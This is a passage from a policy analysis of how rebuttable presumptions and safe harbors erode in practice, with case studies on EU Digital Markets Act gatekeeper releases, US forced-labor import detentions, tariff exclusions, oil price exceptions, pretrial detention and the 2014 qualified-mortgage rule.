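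A similar complaint is that the Commission treated ecosystems inconsistently. It told ByteDance that a company could be a gatekeeper without an ecosystem. Five months later it decided not to designate Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, partly because Microsoft's ecosystem did not help them enough. These positions are easier to reconcile. TikTok had become large without an ecosystem, whereas Edge had few users compared with its main rivals, and the best argument for its importance was that Microsoft installed it on every Windows computer.

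The main argument in the Commission's favor is that it released small services and kept the largest ones. Bing had 3.3% of the clicks on search engines in the EU between 2020 and 2022. Conversations with businesses through Apple's messaging service made up less than 0.2% of those on comparable apps in 2020. Wolters Kluwer notes that the usage figures behind the February 2024 releases were all below 10%, and suggests that a company with a larger service may hesitate to file a rebuttal.

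This defends the Commission's outcomes better than its reasoning. If the Commission did not designate Samsung's browser because few people used it, it should have said so. By accepting the argument about lock-in, it gave larger services a rebuttal they could try too.

So far, companies seem to have drawn a narrower lesson, that small services should be exempt. When ByteDance filed its rebuttal for TikTok Ads in March 2024, it argued that the service was smaller than Microsoft Advertising, which the Commission had declined to designate three weeks earlier, and similar in scale to Samsung's browser. Slippery slope theory predicts this kind of copying, and it happened quickly. But exempting small services is close to the Act's purpose. The Commission cited TikTok Ads' limited share of advertising spending as a reason for not designating it.

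### A rival goes to court over Edge

Opera, a Norwegian browser company, wanted the Commission to designate Edge. Designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users on Windows a menu of competing browsers, probably including Opera. The Commission tried to have Opera's case dismissed because Opera had answered its questionnaire late and incompletely.

The General Court let Opera sue, according to *The General Court upholds the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). Outsiders have no right to take part in an investigation unless the Commission asks them, so the court did not hold Opera's limited answers against it. Opera also had a lot to lose, because the browser choice menu would have shown its browser to all Edge users, a group about as large as Opera's own user base.

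Opera still lost on every point. The reasoning, as reported by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), was that a company can rebut the presumption by showing concretely that its service is small compared with its rivals, and that the number of users does not outweigh all other factors. Edge had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but in December 2022 it accounted for only 5.8% of web page views in Europe, against 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari.

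The court also agreed that Microsoft had limited control over Edge, which runs on Blink, an engine managed by the Chromium project. Opera replied that Microsoft could modify Blink's open code. The court reasoned that doing so could bring back the problem that had led Microsoft to give up its own engine, which was that websites no longer worked well with it. Opera also pointed out that people with a new Windows computer have to use Edge to download another browser. The court accepted this but noted that Chrome and Firefox had overcome the obstacle.

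Opera's strongest argument may have been about which devices to count. On Windows computers, Edge had between 20% and 30% of the time people spent in browsers, several times its share of page views across all devices. The court used the broader figure because the Act defines the category simply as "web browsers". A service looks smaller when it is measured against a larger total, so the choice of comparison can matter as much as the standard of proof.

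A broad category does not always favor the company. Apple offers versions of its App Store for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV, and argued that only the iPhone version met the thresholds. In July 2026 the General Court held that all five were one service because they shared the purpose of connecting app developers with users, as JURIST's *EU General Court upholds Apple's gatekeeper designation under Digital Markets Act* reports. Apple was disputing the boundaries of the service, so the test for rebuttal was not at issue. The court refused to hear Apple's complaints about iMessage because the Commission had decided not to designate that service and its classification had no binding effect. Apple could still appeal on points of law, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

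The General Court therefore chose the broad category in both cases, so the Act still covered Apple's smaller stores but not Edge. A court that always favored the companies, or always favored coverage, would have decided one of the cases differently.

Opera's right to sue provides some of the outside opposition that is missing when an authority hears only from the company. But Opera waited more than two and a half years for a judgment and had to pay the Commission's and Microsoft's costs. The court asked whether the Commission "was entitled" to reach its conclusion, so a somewhat generous release could also survive review. In the European Commission's list of pending cases at the end of 2025, Edge was the only service whose release an outsider had challenged.

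### How Marketplace left the list

Meta's Facebook Marketplace eventually lost its designation in a different way. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited how many listings each user could publish. The Commission had identified business users by their number of listings, so the limit removed its way of counting them. It still designated Marketplace, using data from the previous three years.

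In March 2024 Meta asked the Commission to reverse its decision to list Marketplace, saying that it had removed business users and reserved the service for private individuals. On 23 April 2025 the Commission agreed that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and took it off the list. This was the first time the Commission had removed a service. The Commission did not examine Meta's other argument, that Marketplace was too small to be an important gateway.

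According to the press release *The General Court annuls the decision designating Meta as a gatekeeper* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the General Court annulled the original designation on 3 June 2026. It held that the Commission should have considered the July 2023 changes and explained why Marketplace still let businesses sell to consumers. Meta won because the Commission had not shown that Marketplace was a regulated kind of service, so the ruling did not make the presumption easier to rebut.

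Meta lost on Messenger under the same test the court applied in the ByteDance case. Meta's arguments did not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, so the Commission did not have to open an investigation. The Commission also did not have to leave out Messenger users who used Facebook too.

Meta deliberately reduced Marketplace's count of business users to below the Act's threshold, but whether this undermined the Act depends on what happened to the sellers. If businesses really left Marketplace, few remained there for the Act to protect. However, those that Meta removed lost a way to reach customers, contrary to the Act's purpose. If some stayed and passed as private sellers, the count fell by more than businesses' dependence on Marketplace did. The Commission's annual report does not give enough detail to tell which happened.

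A plain rule with the same threshold would have had the same weakness, because Meta did not need an exception once Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users. The Commission could have tried to keep Marketplace covered by using its power to designate services below the thresholds, which it would not have had under a plain rule. General leniency toward Meta seems an unlikely explanation, since the Commission fined the company €200 million over its advertising model the same day.

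AI developers could copy Meta's approach only before training a model, since they cannot lower their past compute.

### Services below the thresholds

The Commission has also used its discretion to cover more services. On the day it designated the iPhone's operating system, it opened an investigation into the iPad's, which had too few users to meet the threshold. Almost eight months later, in April 2024, it designated iPadOS. It did so because the number of users was close to the threshold and rising, iPads made up 30% to 40% of the tablets sold in the EU in 2022, and both users and app developers found it hard to switch.

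The thresholds worked much worse for cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power and software over the internet. The Act has covered cloud services since 2022, but no provider met the user thresholds, even though Amazon Web Services (AWS) has about 28% of the world market and Microsoft's Azure has 21%. In *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026), Megan Kirkwood cites a Bloomberg report that most cloud business comes from contracts with large organizations, which makes individual users hard to count.

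The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026. Its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that the two companies are the largest cloud providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary technology that makes it hard for customers to leave. Large investments in AI services reinforce this position.

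These cases show that designation is slower and harder without a presumption. When a service is above the thresholds, the Commission can designate it in 45 working days using the company's own figures. The Commission took more than a year with AWS and Azure. These two market leaders had been free of the duties until then because the thresholds suited consumer services better than cloud services.

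### Negotiated exceptions or correct sorting?

A rule that applied the same thresholds without exceptions would have covered services such as Bing and Samsung's browser but missed AWS, Azure and iPadOS. If the Commission's decisions on all these services were correct, its discretion prevented 12 false positives and three false negatives. Bostoen and Monti likewise describe rebuttal as a guard against false positives and designation below the thresholds as a guard against false negatives.

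The published reasons mostly support this view. They concern how many people use a service, how much businesses depend on it and how much control its owner has over it. None of the known releases was conditional on a promise of better behavior. In the Edge investigation, the Commission also sought outside opinions, and fewer than a third of the business users and other participants regarded the browser as important or crucial.

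There are still grounds for suspicion, because all five services that reached a market investigation escaped designation, a pattern that Wolters Kluwer also points out. The "manifestly" test may be so demanding that only companies with sound arguments get that far. Or officials who have already called a company's arguments serious may be reluctant to reject them five months later. Five services from three companies, four of them cleared on the same day, are too few to decide between these explanations. One designation after an investigation would greatly weaken that suspicion.

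Microsoft and Apple, which are among the companies that deal with the Commission most often, account for seven of the 12 releases. This fits the theory that repeat players do well. But they also own many services that are large enough to be presumed gateways and too small to matter much, and both remain gatekeepers for their most important services. Companies with only one large service at stake provide a better test. Samsung and X left the Act's scope entirely, while ByteDance did not, and these results again match the size of the service more closely than the company's bargaining position.

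A drawback of measuring a service against its rivals is that its release then depends on what the rivals do. Edge could keep all its users and still become less of a gateway because Chrome had grown. The AI Act's comparison with the "most advanced models" has the same drawback.

A release can also become outdated. The Commission acknowledged in 2024 that Microsoft's AI features might make Edge more important to businesses. It must review each gatekeeper's list of services at least every three years, and can add any service that has become an important gateway. By the end of 2025, it had released ten services and had not brought any of them back.

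## Official records of exceptions in trade, energy and criminal law

The European Commission has ruled on a few dozen services under the Digital Markets Act, but US customs officers have stopped more than 18,000 shipments under a presumption about forced labor, and a presumption in favor of detention covers more than two-fifths of federal criminal defendants. Records of that many cases can show who obtains exceptions as well as how many do. Two other American programs, the 2018 tariffs on Chinese goods and the oil price controls of the 1970s, were plain rules from which an agency could grant exemptions. They are a useful comparison because exemptions are part of how a rule works in practice.

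### The presumption against goods from Xinjiang

The United States has banned imports made with forced labor for almost a century, but for most of that time the ban had a large exception. It covered goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity to meet "consumptive demand", according to the Department of Homeland Security's report to Congress, *2025 Updates to the Strategy to Prevent the Importation of Goods* (2025). The exception depended on how much Americans wanted the goods, not on how they were made. Congress repealed it in a 2015 trade law.

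US Customs and Border Protection must have a reasonable suspicion about particular goods before it can block them with a withhold release order. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency issued two such orders in 2024 and five in 2025.

The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act put the burden on importers instead. Since June 2022 it has presumed that forced labor went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, or by any company on an official Entity List. Even a shirt sewn in Vietnam is therefore covered if its cotton came from Xinjiang.

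To obtain an exception, an importer must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that no forced labor went into the goods. It must also have followed the government's guidance on checking suppliers and answered all of CBP's questions. CBP then has 30 days to send Congress a public report that identifies the goods and the evidence. Even under Morgan's version of a presumption, the importer would only have to show that forced labor was improbable.

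An importer can avoid this burden by showing that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company. CBP calls this an applicability review, and its *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal* (2026) lists it separately from a request for an exception. Suppose CBP detains solar panels because it suspects that their polysilicon, the purified silicon in the cells, came from Xinjiang. If the importer can trace the polysilicon to Germany, CBP releases the panels without considering working conditions. If the polysilicon came from Xinjiang, the importer has to show how every supplier treated its workers, and a gap in the evidence for even one supplier can undermine the whole request, according to McAllister and colleagues.

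The importer has 30 days to answer a detention notice. If CBP has already established the link to Xinjiang, it excludes the goods immediately, and the importer can export them, destroy them or protest within 180 days.

### What the customs figures count

In fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, CBP stopped about 7,325 shipments and later released about 6.5% of them, or about 480, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). CBP's public dashboard does not separate applicability releases from exceptions, so 480 is an upper limit on the number of exceptions granted. The true number is probably far lower, because each exception would have required a public report to Congress, and several hundred such reports would be hard to miss.

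Release rates were much higher at first. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* records that CBP had released 37.7% of the first 4,269 shipments it stopped. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* suggests that high release rates may mean CBP lacks the staff to apply the "clear and convincing" standard consistently. That inference would be fair if the releases were exceptions, but an importer who shows that its cotton came from Texas never has to meet that standard. A high release rate may therefore only mean that CBP stopped many shipments with no link to Xinjiang. Still, an overworked officer could accept doubtful papers about the cotton's origin, and Congress would receive no report of it.

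By August 2025, CBP had stopped more than 16,700 shipments worth almost $3.7 billion and denied entry to more than 10,000 of them, worth almost $900 million, according to RTTNews. The denied shipments were therefore worth about $90,000 on average, compared with about $420,000 for the others, which CBP had released or was still examining.

Tracing a supply chain probably costs about as much for a small shipment as for a large one, so importers of cheap goods may have given up while importers of expensive goods filed the paperwork. But the figures would look the same if expensive goods, such as electronics, had fewer links to Xinjiang, and CBP doesn't publish the data needed to distinguish the two explanations.

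### A longer list and fewer stops

The presumption's formal scope has grown. The Entity List went from 20 companies in 2022 to 144 in August 2025, and the government added another 43 a year later, according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026). Newsroom America (2026) reports that three genomics companies followed in October. The government first told importers to treat sectors including cotton, tomatoes and polysilicon as high priorities, and it has since added others, including aluminum, seafood, copper, lithium and steel.

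CBP has been stopping fewer shipments. The Capitol Forum found that it stopped 40% fewer between March and July 2025 than in the same months a year earlier, and Covington describes a marked fall in detentions since January 2025. *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (Miller, 2026) reports that CBP flagged goods worth $69.16 million in the last quarter of 2025. The average for the first three years was about $300 million a quarter.

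Later counts will be hard to compare with these. According to CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026), the dashboard now counts each import transaction as a shipment and uses revised definitions. McAllister and colleagues, who used later figures, concluded that enforcement in fiscal year 2026 was generally in line with 2025. This is consistent with a fall since January 2025 if 2026 continued at the lower level.

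Companies change suppliers gradually, so a 40% drop within a year looks more like a change in how customs officers were spending their time than a sign that importers have left Xinjiang. The decline could still be good news, because CBP has less to stop if importers have moved their supply chains. CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* warns against judging the law by whether CBP catches every prohibited shipment, and calls its impact "enormous".

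If so, the presumption has lost force even though no one has rebutted it, narrowed its scope or changed its text, because the burden of proof matters only once CBP notices a shipment. The AI Act depends less on inspection because providers must report their own models, but the Commission still has to find providers that don't.

### Exclusions from the 2018 tariffs

Customs officers could tell from the paperwork whether the tariffs on Chinese goods applied. Any product from China on the government's list was subject to the extra duty, and the importer had no presumption to rebut. The first tariffs took effect in July 2018, and by September 2019 the tariffs covered almost all of the roughly $550 billion of goods that the United States imported from China each year, according to ProMarket.

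The Office of the US Trade Representative could exclude a product from the tariffs on Chinese goods at a company's request. It asked whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial policy. No statute set a standard of proof, and the office decided how much weight to give each answer. It published the requests and its decisions, so outsiders could study them.

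In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues tested whether companies' political connections affected their chances of getting a tariff exemption. They examined 7,015 applications, of which the office approved 1,022, or about 15%, according to the magazine Reason. They found that companies that reported spending more on lobbying were more likely to succeed, and that past donations to the Republicans, who then controlled the executive branch, raised the likelihood of approval, while donations to the Democrats lowered it.

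The most telling result is that donations to Democrats were associated with less success in winning exclusions. Companies that donate are often large and can afford good lawyers, but that would lead one to expect more success, even from an impartial office. A possible explanation is that the two parties' donors work in different industries, some of which had stronger claims under the official criteria. Ruling this out would require comparing companies with equally strong claims, and an outsider can judge a claim's strength only roughly from an application form.

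A Cato Institute brief based on the study reports that applications that met the stated criteria also did better, so connections influenced the process without replacing the criteria. It also notes that the findings cover a single administration and that the next one processed relatively few exemptions. Jesus Salas, one of the four researchers, called the process "a very effective spoils system", and ProMarket described the findings as strong evidence of a quid pro quo. The pattern is consistent with a trade of money for favors, but also with officials preferring political allies without any bargain.

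Either way, this counts as erosion because some approvals depended on facts unrelated to the purpose of the tariffs. The program refused about 85% of the applications in the sample, so the tariffs would have seemed fairly strict to anyone who looked only at the approval rate.

The tariffs also show that a plain rule does not protect against negotiated exceptions if an agency has the power to exempt. Importers asking for a tariff exclusion had to persuade an office that the exclusion was a good idea. That leaves more room for unrecorded preferences than the forced-labor presumption, which requires importers to prove a fact about their goods.

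### The oil-price exceptions process

In January 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, the federal government introduced two-tier price controls, as *New England Petroleum v. Federal Energy Admin* (1978) describes. The rules held "old" crude oil to a low price and allowed other oil to sell for more. They applied to thousands of wells and refineries with very different costs, and Congress wanted a way to relieve companies that the rules burdened unusually heavily.

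*The FERC Adjustments Process* (1980) explains that such procedures exist because the generality that attracts policymakers to rules is also the main source of complaints about them. Congress required a similar procedure for natural gas in 1978.

Under 42 USC 7194, the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals could grant relief if an adjustment was necessary to prevent "special hardship, inequity, or unfair distribution of burdens". Each decision had to explain which of these standards the office had used and how they fit the facts. In *Bonnaffons v. United States Dept. of Energy* (1980), a federal court in Washington held that the statute gave the office broad discretion to fashion relief, and thought that an exceptions process had to be able to deal with unforeseen situations.

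Suppose the ceiling for old oil is $5 a barrel and a producer has an aging well that costs $6 a barrel to run. Without relief, the producer will shut the well and worsen the oil shortage, so the office lets it charge $7. The exception is sensible, but every other producer with costs above $5 has the same hardship. The office has to decide which costs count and how much profit is fair, and after doing this for a few dozen wells, it has in effect written a second price schedule.

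In *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (*Duke Law Journal*, 1984), the legal scholar Peter Schuck used four cases at the Department of Energy to study how exceptions turn into energy policy. He was interested in the conflict between two ideas of justice, one that treats everyone alike under a general rule and one that adjusts the rule to each person's circumstances. Four case studies can show how exceptions become policy but not how often, and they don't provide an approval rate to compare with the one for tariffs.

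The wording of the test probably contributed to the problem, because "unfair distribution of burdens" compares a company with its competitors. If the office relieves one refiner, its rivals carry a relatively heavier burden and can complain of unfairness themselves. Each exception therefore strengthens the next applicant's case, even if the office is impartial and explains everything it does. By contrast, a company that proves the rule doesn't fit its well gives competitors no new argument, because whether a well produces old oil doesn't depend on how other companies are treated.

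### Detention before trial

The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allows a federal judge to jail a defendant before trial if no conditions of release would reasonably assure that the defendant returns to court and endangers nobody. Release is the normal starting point, but for some charges the Act presumes that no conditions would be enough. The main trigger for this presumption is a drug charge with a maximum sentence of ten years or more. Certain firearms, terrorism and trafficking charges and sex offenses against minors also trigger it.

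Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp explain in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited* that a defendant needs only "some" evidence to rebut the presumption for detention, and that the government keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. This is Thayer's version of a presumption, but slightly weaker in one respect, because a judge may release a defendant who offers no evidence. Among US presumptions with official records, this should be one of the easiest to overcome.

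In 2017, Austin, in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates*, published the first known study of what happens in practice. It covered 568,195 defendants from fiscal years 2005 to 2015 and left out people without legal immigration status, whom judges usually detain anyway. The federal courts score defendants on 11 questions about matters such as criminal record, employment and drug use, and sort them into five risk categories. Austin compared defendants in the same category with and without the presumption. Austin and colleagues later repeated the exercise with 345,844 defendants from 2016 to 2022:

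| Risk category | Released 2005–2015, no presumption | Released 2005–2015, presumption | Released 2016–2022, no presumption | Released 2016–2022, presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 94% | 68% | 86% | 64% |
| 2 | 80% | 63% | 71% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% | 49% | 43% |
| 4 | 33% | 32% | 27% | 26% |

The presumption seems to matter most for low-risk defendants. Judges detain most people in the highest risk categories with or without it. If judges had released defendants in categories 1 and 2 who were under the presumption at the same rate as those who were not, about 5,500 more people would have been released between 2016 and 2022. Austin estimated that detaining low-risk defendants under the presumption cost $246 million in the earlier period, not counting sex offense cases.

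The later study found little sign that released defendants who faced serious charges were more dangerous than their risk scores suggested, which would be the obvious defense of the presumption. In category 1, courts recorded new arrests for 3.4% of defendants under the presumption and 2.7% of the others, and new arrests for violence for 0.4% of both groups. In category 3, 8.9% of defendants under the presumption were arrested again, compared with 11.2% of the others.

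These figures are less informative about the defendants who stayed in jail, who might have done worse if released. Judges presumably released the defendants who seemed safest, and they attached more conditions to those releases, an average of 11.7 in category 1 compared with 6.5 for defendants outside the presumption.

The two groups are also hard to compare because the charge triggers the presumption, so they face different charges. In the later study's breakdown of drug, property, weapons and sex offenses, about half of the category 1 defendants under the presumption faced sex charges, while more than nine in ten of the others faced property charges. A judge might hesitate to release someone accused of abusing a child even without the presumption. Austin and colleagues saw the same trend when they held the type of offense constant, but they warn that offense and presumption overlap too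 closely to separate cleanly. The gap of 22 percentage points in category 1 is therefore best read as the most that the presumption could explain.

### Why a weak presumption is hard to rebut

Part of the explanation may be that people in the courts have misunderstood the law. Austin wrote in 2017 that a defendant had to overcome the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence, an error the later article corrected. Austin worked in the national office that oversees federal pretrial services, and if a specialist there thought the standard was that high, some officers and judges probably did too.

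Pretrial services officers, who advise judges on release, may have made the presumption stricter. Court policy forbids them to consider the presumption because they are not trained in the rules of evidence. Yet in the later study they recommended release for 94% of category 1 defendants outside the presumption and 67% of those under it, a wider gap than in the judges' decisions. School officials in Texas similarly treated the edge of a safe harbor as a limit. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy has argued that the presumption must never work like a mandate for detention, which suggests that some judges were treating it as one.

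Officials also have more to fear from one kind of mistake than the other. A judge may be named in the newspapers if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. In the tariff program, officials had more reason to fear wrongly refusing an exception, since only refused applicants were likely to complain. A presumption is therefore likely to become harder to rebut when officials mainly fear granting an exception wrongly, and easier when they mainly fear refusing one wrongly.

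Detention also makes it harder for a defendant to rebut the presumption. A company can prepare its case over months with its staff and records at hand, while a detained defendant may have a few days to prepare from a cell with a lawyer he has just met.

The overall federal release rate fell from 76% in 1983 to 29% in 2024, or to 47% if undocumented noncitizens are excluded. Austin and colleagues attribute this fall almost directly to the 1984 Act and its presumption, which is probably too strong. Release rates for the lowest-risk defendants outside the presumption also fell, from 94% to 86% between the two studies, and immigration cases, in which judges rarely grant release, doubled as a share of the total between 2001 and 2024. A bill to drop the presumption in drug cases reached Congress in 2021 and again in 2023 but had not passed by the time of the second study.

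### Proof, publicity and the number of exceptions

| Program | Trigger | What an applicant must show | Who decides | What becomes public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-labor presumption | Link to Xinjiang or a listed company | No forced labor, by clear and convincing evidence | Customs agency | A report on each exception | About 6.5% of shipments stopped in 2025 released on any ground |
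| 2018 China tariffs | Listed product from China | That the agency's criteria favor exclusion | Trade Representative | Requests and decisions | About 15% of sampled requests approved |
| Oil price controls | Sale of price-controlled oil | Hardship, inequity or unfair burden | Hearings office in the Energy Department | Reasons for each decision | Case studies of exceptions that became policy |
| Detention presumption | Criminal charge and maximum sentence | Some evidence of no flight risk or danger | Judge | Court hearing, written reasons for detention | 64% of lowest-risk defendants released, against 86% of others |

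The forced-labor presumption has the highest standard of proof and requires reports to Congress, and it has apparently produced the fewest exceptions. The oil program had the loosest test, and its exceptions gradually became policy. So far this supports the idea that a demanding standard keeps exceptions from eroding a presumption.

The detention presumption has the lowest standard of proof, yet it has kept thousands of low-risk people in jail. Under the Digital Markets Act, companies that chose to file have had a high success rate even though the test is strict. The consequences officials expect to face for a wrong decision evidently matter more than what the law requires an applicant to prove.

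Publicity also has a mixed record. The Trade Representative published its decisions and still favored political friends, though publication let researchers discover this afterwards, which confidential files would have prevented. CBP's reports to Congress may have a stronger effect because they single out each exception. An official who has to explain one release to a hostile committee may be more careful than one whose decision is among thousands on a website.

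Comparing the four programs cannot separate these influences, because no two programs differ in only one respect. The forced-labor law also had overwhelming support from both parties, so CBP might have granted few exceptions even under a much weaker standard. The outcomes are measured against different totals (shipments, applications and defendants). These programs are also well documented partly because they were controversial, so an uncontroversial presumption that works as intended is less likely to be among them.

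CBP's files could provide a better test. An importer facing a withhold release order can also argue that its goods involved no forced labor, but it does not have to meet the higher standard of proof in the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. CBP therefore decides the same question under two burdens of proof. If it published how often importers of similar goods succeed under each, the effect of the higher burden would be much easier to see.

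### Pressure on the scope of the law

There is better evidence that a high standard of proof leads parties to dispute whether a law applies to them. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, importers of detained goods have good reason to dispute where the cotton came from before they try to prove how the pickers were treated. Companies on the Act's Entity List have begun to dispute their listing. Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, went to the U.S. Court of International Trade after the government refused to remove it from the list. It argued that the government had relied on mere "reasonable cause to believe" that it belonged there, and had misread the Act's provision on moving workers "out of" Xinjiang. In 2026 the court granted part of its motion.

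Such a challenge is attractive because the two standards of proof differ. The government needs only reasonable cause to list a company, but the company's customers need clear and convincing evidence to import its goods. If the company gets off the list, and the goods have no other link to Xinjiang, its customers can import them without that evidence.

In criminal cases, prosecutors largely control whether the presumption applies through their choice of charge. The presumption covers an assault with a gun but not one with a knife. Austin had to put such offenses in a separate group because the statute cited in the court records did not show which weapon was involved. A defendant who persuades the prosecutor to drop a firearms charge may avoid the presumption without arguing about flight or danger.

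Scope disputes are often legitimate. A presumption about Xinjiang cotton does not apply to cotton from Texas, and a release on that ground corrects a mistake. But the duty to report to Congress covers only exceptions, so CBP can release a shipment after an applicability review without reporting it. An official who wants to help an importer, or just to avoid trouble, therefore has good reason to decide the case on where the goods came from rather than grant an exception.

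## Statistical studies of behavior at the edge of a safe harbor

Official records count people who asked for an exception but not those who changed their conduct to avoid needing one, such as a lender who reduces a loan to fit within a safe harbor. Economists can detect such changes when thousands of people make decisions near the same legal threshold, and they have done so for two American safe harbors, one for mortgage lenders and one for executives who sell their own company's shares.

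### Two ways to detect a line's effect

Researchers measure bunching just inside a safe harbor's limit by comparing the actual number of cases at each value with the number expected without the limit. They usually estimate the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the values farther away. Suppose 1,000 loans would have exceeded a limit if it had not existed. If only 650 exceed it and 200 extra loans appear just below it, lenders moved 200 loans inside the limit and the other 150 were never made.

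The second method compares affected and unaffected groups before and after a change in the law. If interest rates rise by 0.30 percentage points on loans a new rule covers and by 0.18 points on similar loans it does not cover, researchers attribute the remaining 0.12 points to the rule. This assumes that rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so researchers check whether they did in earlier years.

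Both methods can show that people responded to a line, but finding out whether the response served the law's purpose requires data on outcomes such as unpaid loans.

### The mortgage rule of 2014

After the financial crisis, Congress required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment that the borrower could repay. This is a standard, and a lender who violates it may owe damages. Congress also created a category of "qualified mortgages", which the law presumes to comply, and left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's definition, a qualified mortgage could not run for more than 30 years or have interest-only payments, and its fees generally could not exceed 3% of the loan. The borrower's monthly debt payments could not exceed 43% of income.

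Congress had not specified whether the presumption was conclusive or rebuttable, and CFPB (2013) used both forms. A qualified mortgage got a full safe harbor if its annual cost was less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate. A more expensive one got only a rebuttable presumption, which a borrower could defeat by showing, for example, that they had too little income left to live on. Loans that were not qualified mortgages got neither protection. This presumption favors the regulated company, whereas the AI Act's counts against it.

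The rule took effect on January 10, 2014, with a large temporary exemption. Loans above the 43% limit could still qualify if they were eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The limit therefore applied mainly to "jumbo" loans, which are too large for those companies to buy and made up about 5% of the market. Researchers could use the exempt loans as a comparison group.

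### Loans that moved and loans that vanished

In *Regulating Household Leverage*, the main study of the 43% limit, DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020) found that the rule eliminated 15% of the affected loans and pushed another 20% below the limit. Interest rates on the loans that stayed above it rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points. On a $640,000 loan, the average for jumbo loans in the sample, this adds roughly $640 to $960 to the first year's interest.

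To estimate what lenders would have done without the rule, DeFusco and colleagues started with the distribution of jumbo loans in 2013 and adjusted it by the changes they saw in smaller, exempt loans. A smooth curve would have been a poor guide because many lenders already had their own limit of 45%. They tested the method on earlier years, when there was no new rule. In more than half of the one-point ranges, its prediction was within 10% of the true number of loans.

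The fall in lending was much larger than the rise in price can explain. Earlier research suggested that an increase of 0.15 points would lead borrowers to reduce their loans by less than half a percent. But the average jumbo borrower above the line in 2013 had a ratio of 45% and a loan of $622,000, and would have needed to borrow about 4.4% less to get under 43%. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from lenders refusing to make the loans at all.

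Lenders that relied on brokers or other outside firms withdrew the most. Their share of jumbo loans above the line fell by about 30 percentage points relative to their share below it. A lender has to show in court that it checked the borrower's income properly, and it may not trust a broker to collect documents that would prove this.

Some borrowers may have got below the 43% limit by switching to an adjustable-rate mortgage, which usually starts with lower payments and so reduces the ratio. After the rule took effect, such loans became more common just below 43% in the jumbo market but not in the exempt market. DeFusco and colleagues calculate that switching could account for at most 12% of the fixed-rate loans that seemed to have vanished. Any borrowers who did switch met the numerical limit by taking on a different risk, since their payments could rise later.

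### Borrowers just outside the line

Other studies found responses of very different sizes. *The Effects of the Ability-to-Repay / Qualified Mortgage Rule on Mortgage Lending* (Hizmo and Sherlund 2018) followed mostly small lenders for almost five years after the rule took effect. The *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (CFPB 2019) used application records from nine larger lenders. *Effects of the Ability to Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rules* (Bhutta and Ringo 2015) covered nearly all lending in metropolitan areas, but could only approximate borrowers' debt-to-income ratios because the data left out their other debts.

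| Study | Loans covered | Change in lending at high debt ratios |
|---|---|---|
| DeFusco and colleagues | Fixed-rate jumbo purchase loans, 2013–2014 | 15% eliminated, 20% moved below 43% |
| Hizmo and Sherlund | Loans not eligible for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, 2013–2018 | Share above 43% fell by about 60% in 2014, later recovered to near its old level |
| CFPB | Non-qualified purchase applications at nine lenders, 2014–2016 | 63–70% of approvals displaced |
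| Bhutta and Ringo | Home purchase and refinance loans, around January 10, 2014 | No sudden change in an approximate measure |

These figures use different totals, so they conflict less than they seem to. The lack of change in Bhutta and Ringo's data is also unsurprising, since most of the market was exempt.

The recovery that Hizmo and Sherlund found suggests that much of lenders' early retreat came from uncertainty. Lenders first turned borrowers away, then made the loans again at a higher price as they learned what the legal risk cost. The extra interest on loans above the line rose from about 0.07 percentage points in 2014 to 0.38 in 2017. A study limited to a safe harbor's first year could therefore make a temporary adjustment look permanent.

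Many of the borrowers whom lenders turned away could probably have repaid. The CFPB found that the average credit score and income of rejected applicants rose after the rule took effect. The share of loans that fell seriously behind within two years stayed at 0.6%, though it should have fallen if lenders had been screening out the riskiest borrowers. The CFPB concluded that lenders were mainly avoiding lawsuits. The nine lenders gave up $20 million to $26 million a year in profits by turning these borrowers away.

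Some evidence is more favorable to the rule. Among exempt loans above 43%, the share that fell behind rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, so the non-qualified loans improved by comparison. Credit was also unusually tight in 2014, which left few bad loans for the rule to prevent. But DeFusco and colleagues estimated that applying the limit to the whole market before the crisis would have lowered the five-year default rate on 2007 loans, which was as high as 24%, by only about 0.2 percentage points.

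*Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (Georgetown Law Journal, 2020) argues that the rule's main value is protecting the financial system. It responds to a 2015 critique that predicted lenders would underestimate their liability during a housing boom. Data from a cautious market cannot settle that dispute, because the critique is about how lenders behave when they feel safe.

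### A safe harbor next to a rebuttable presumption

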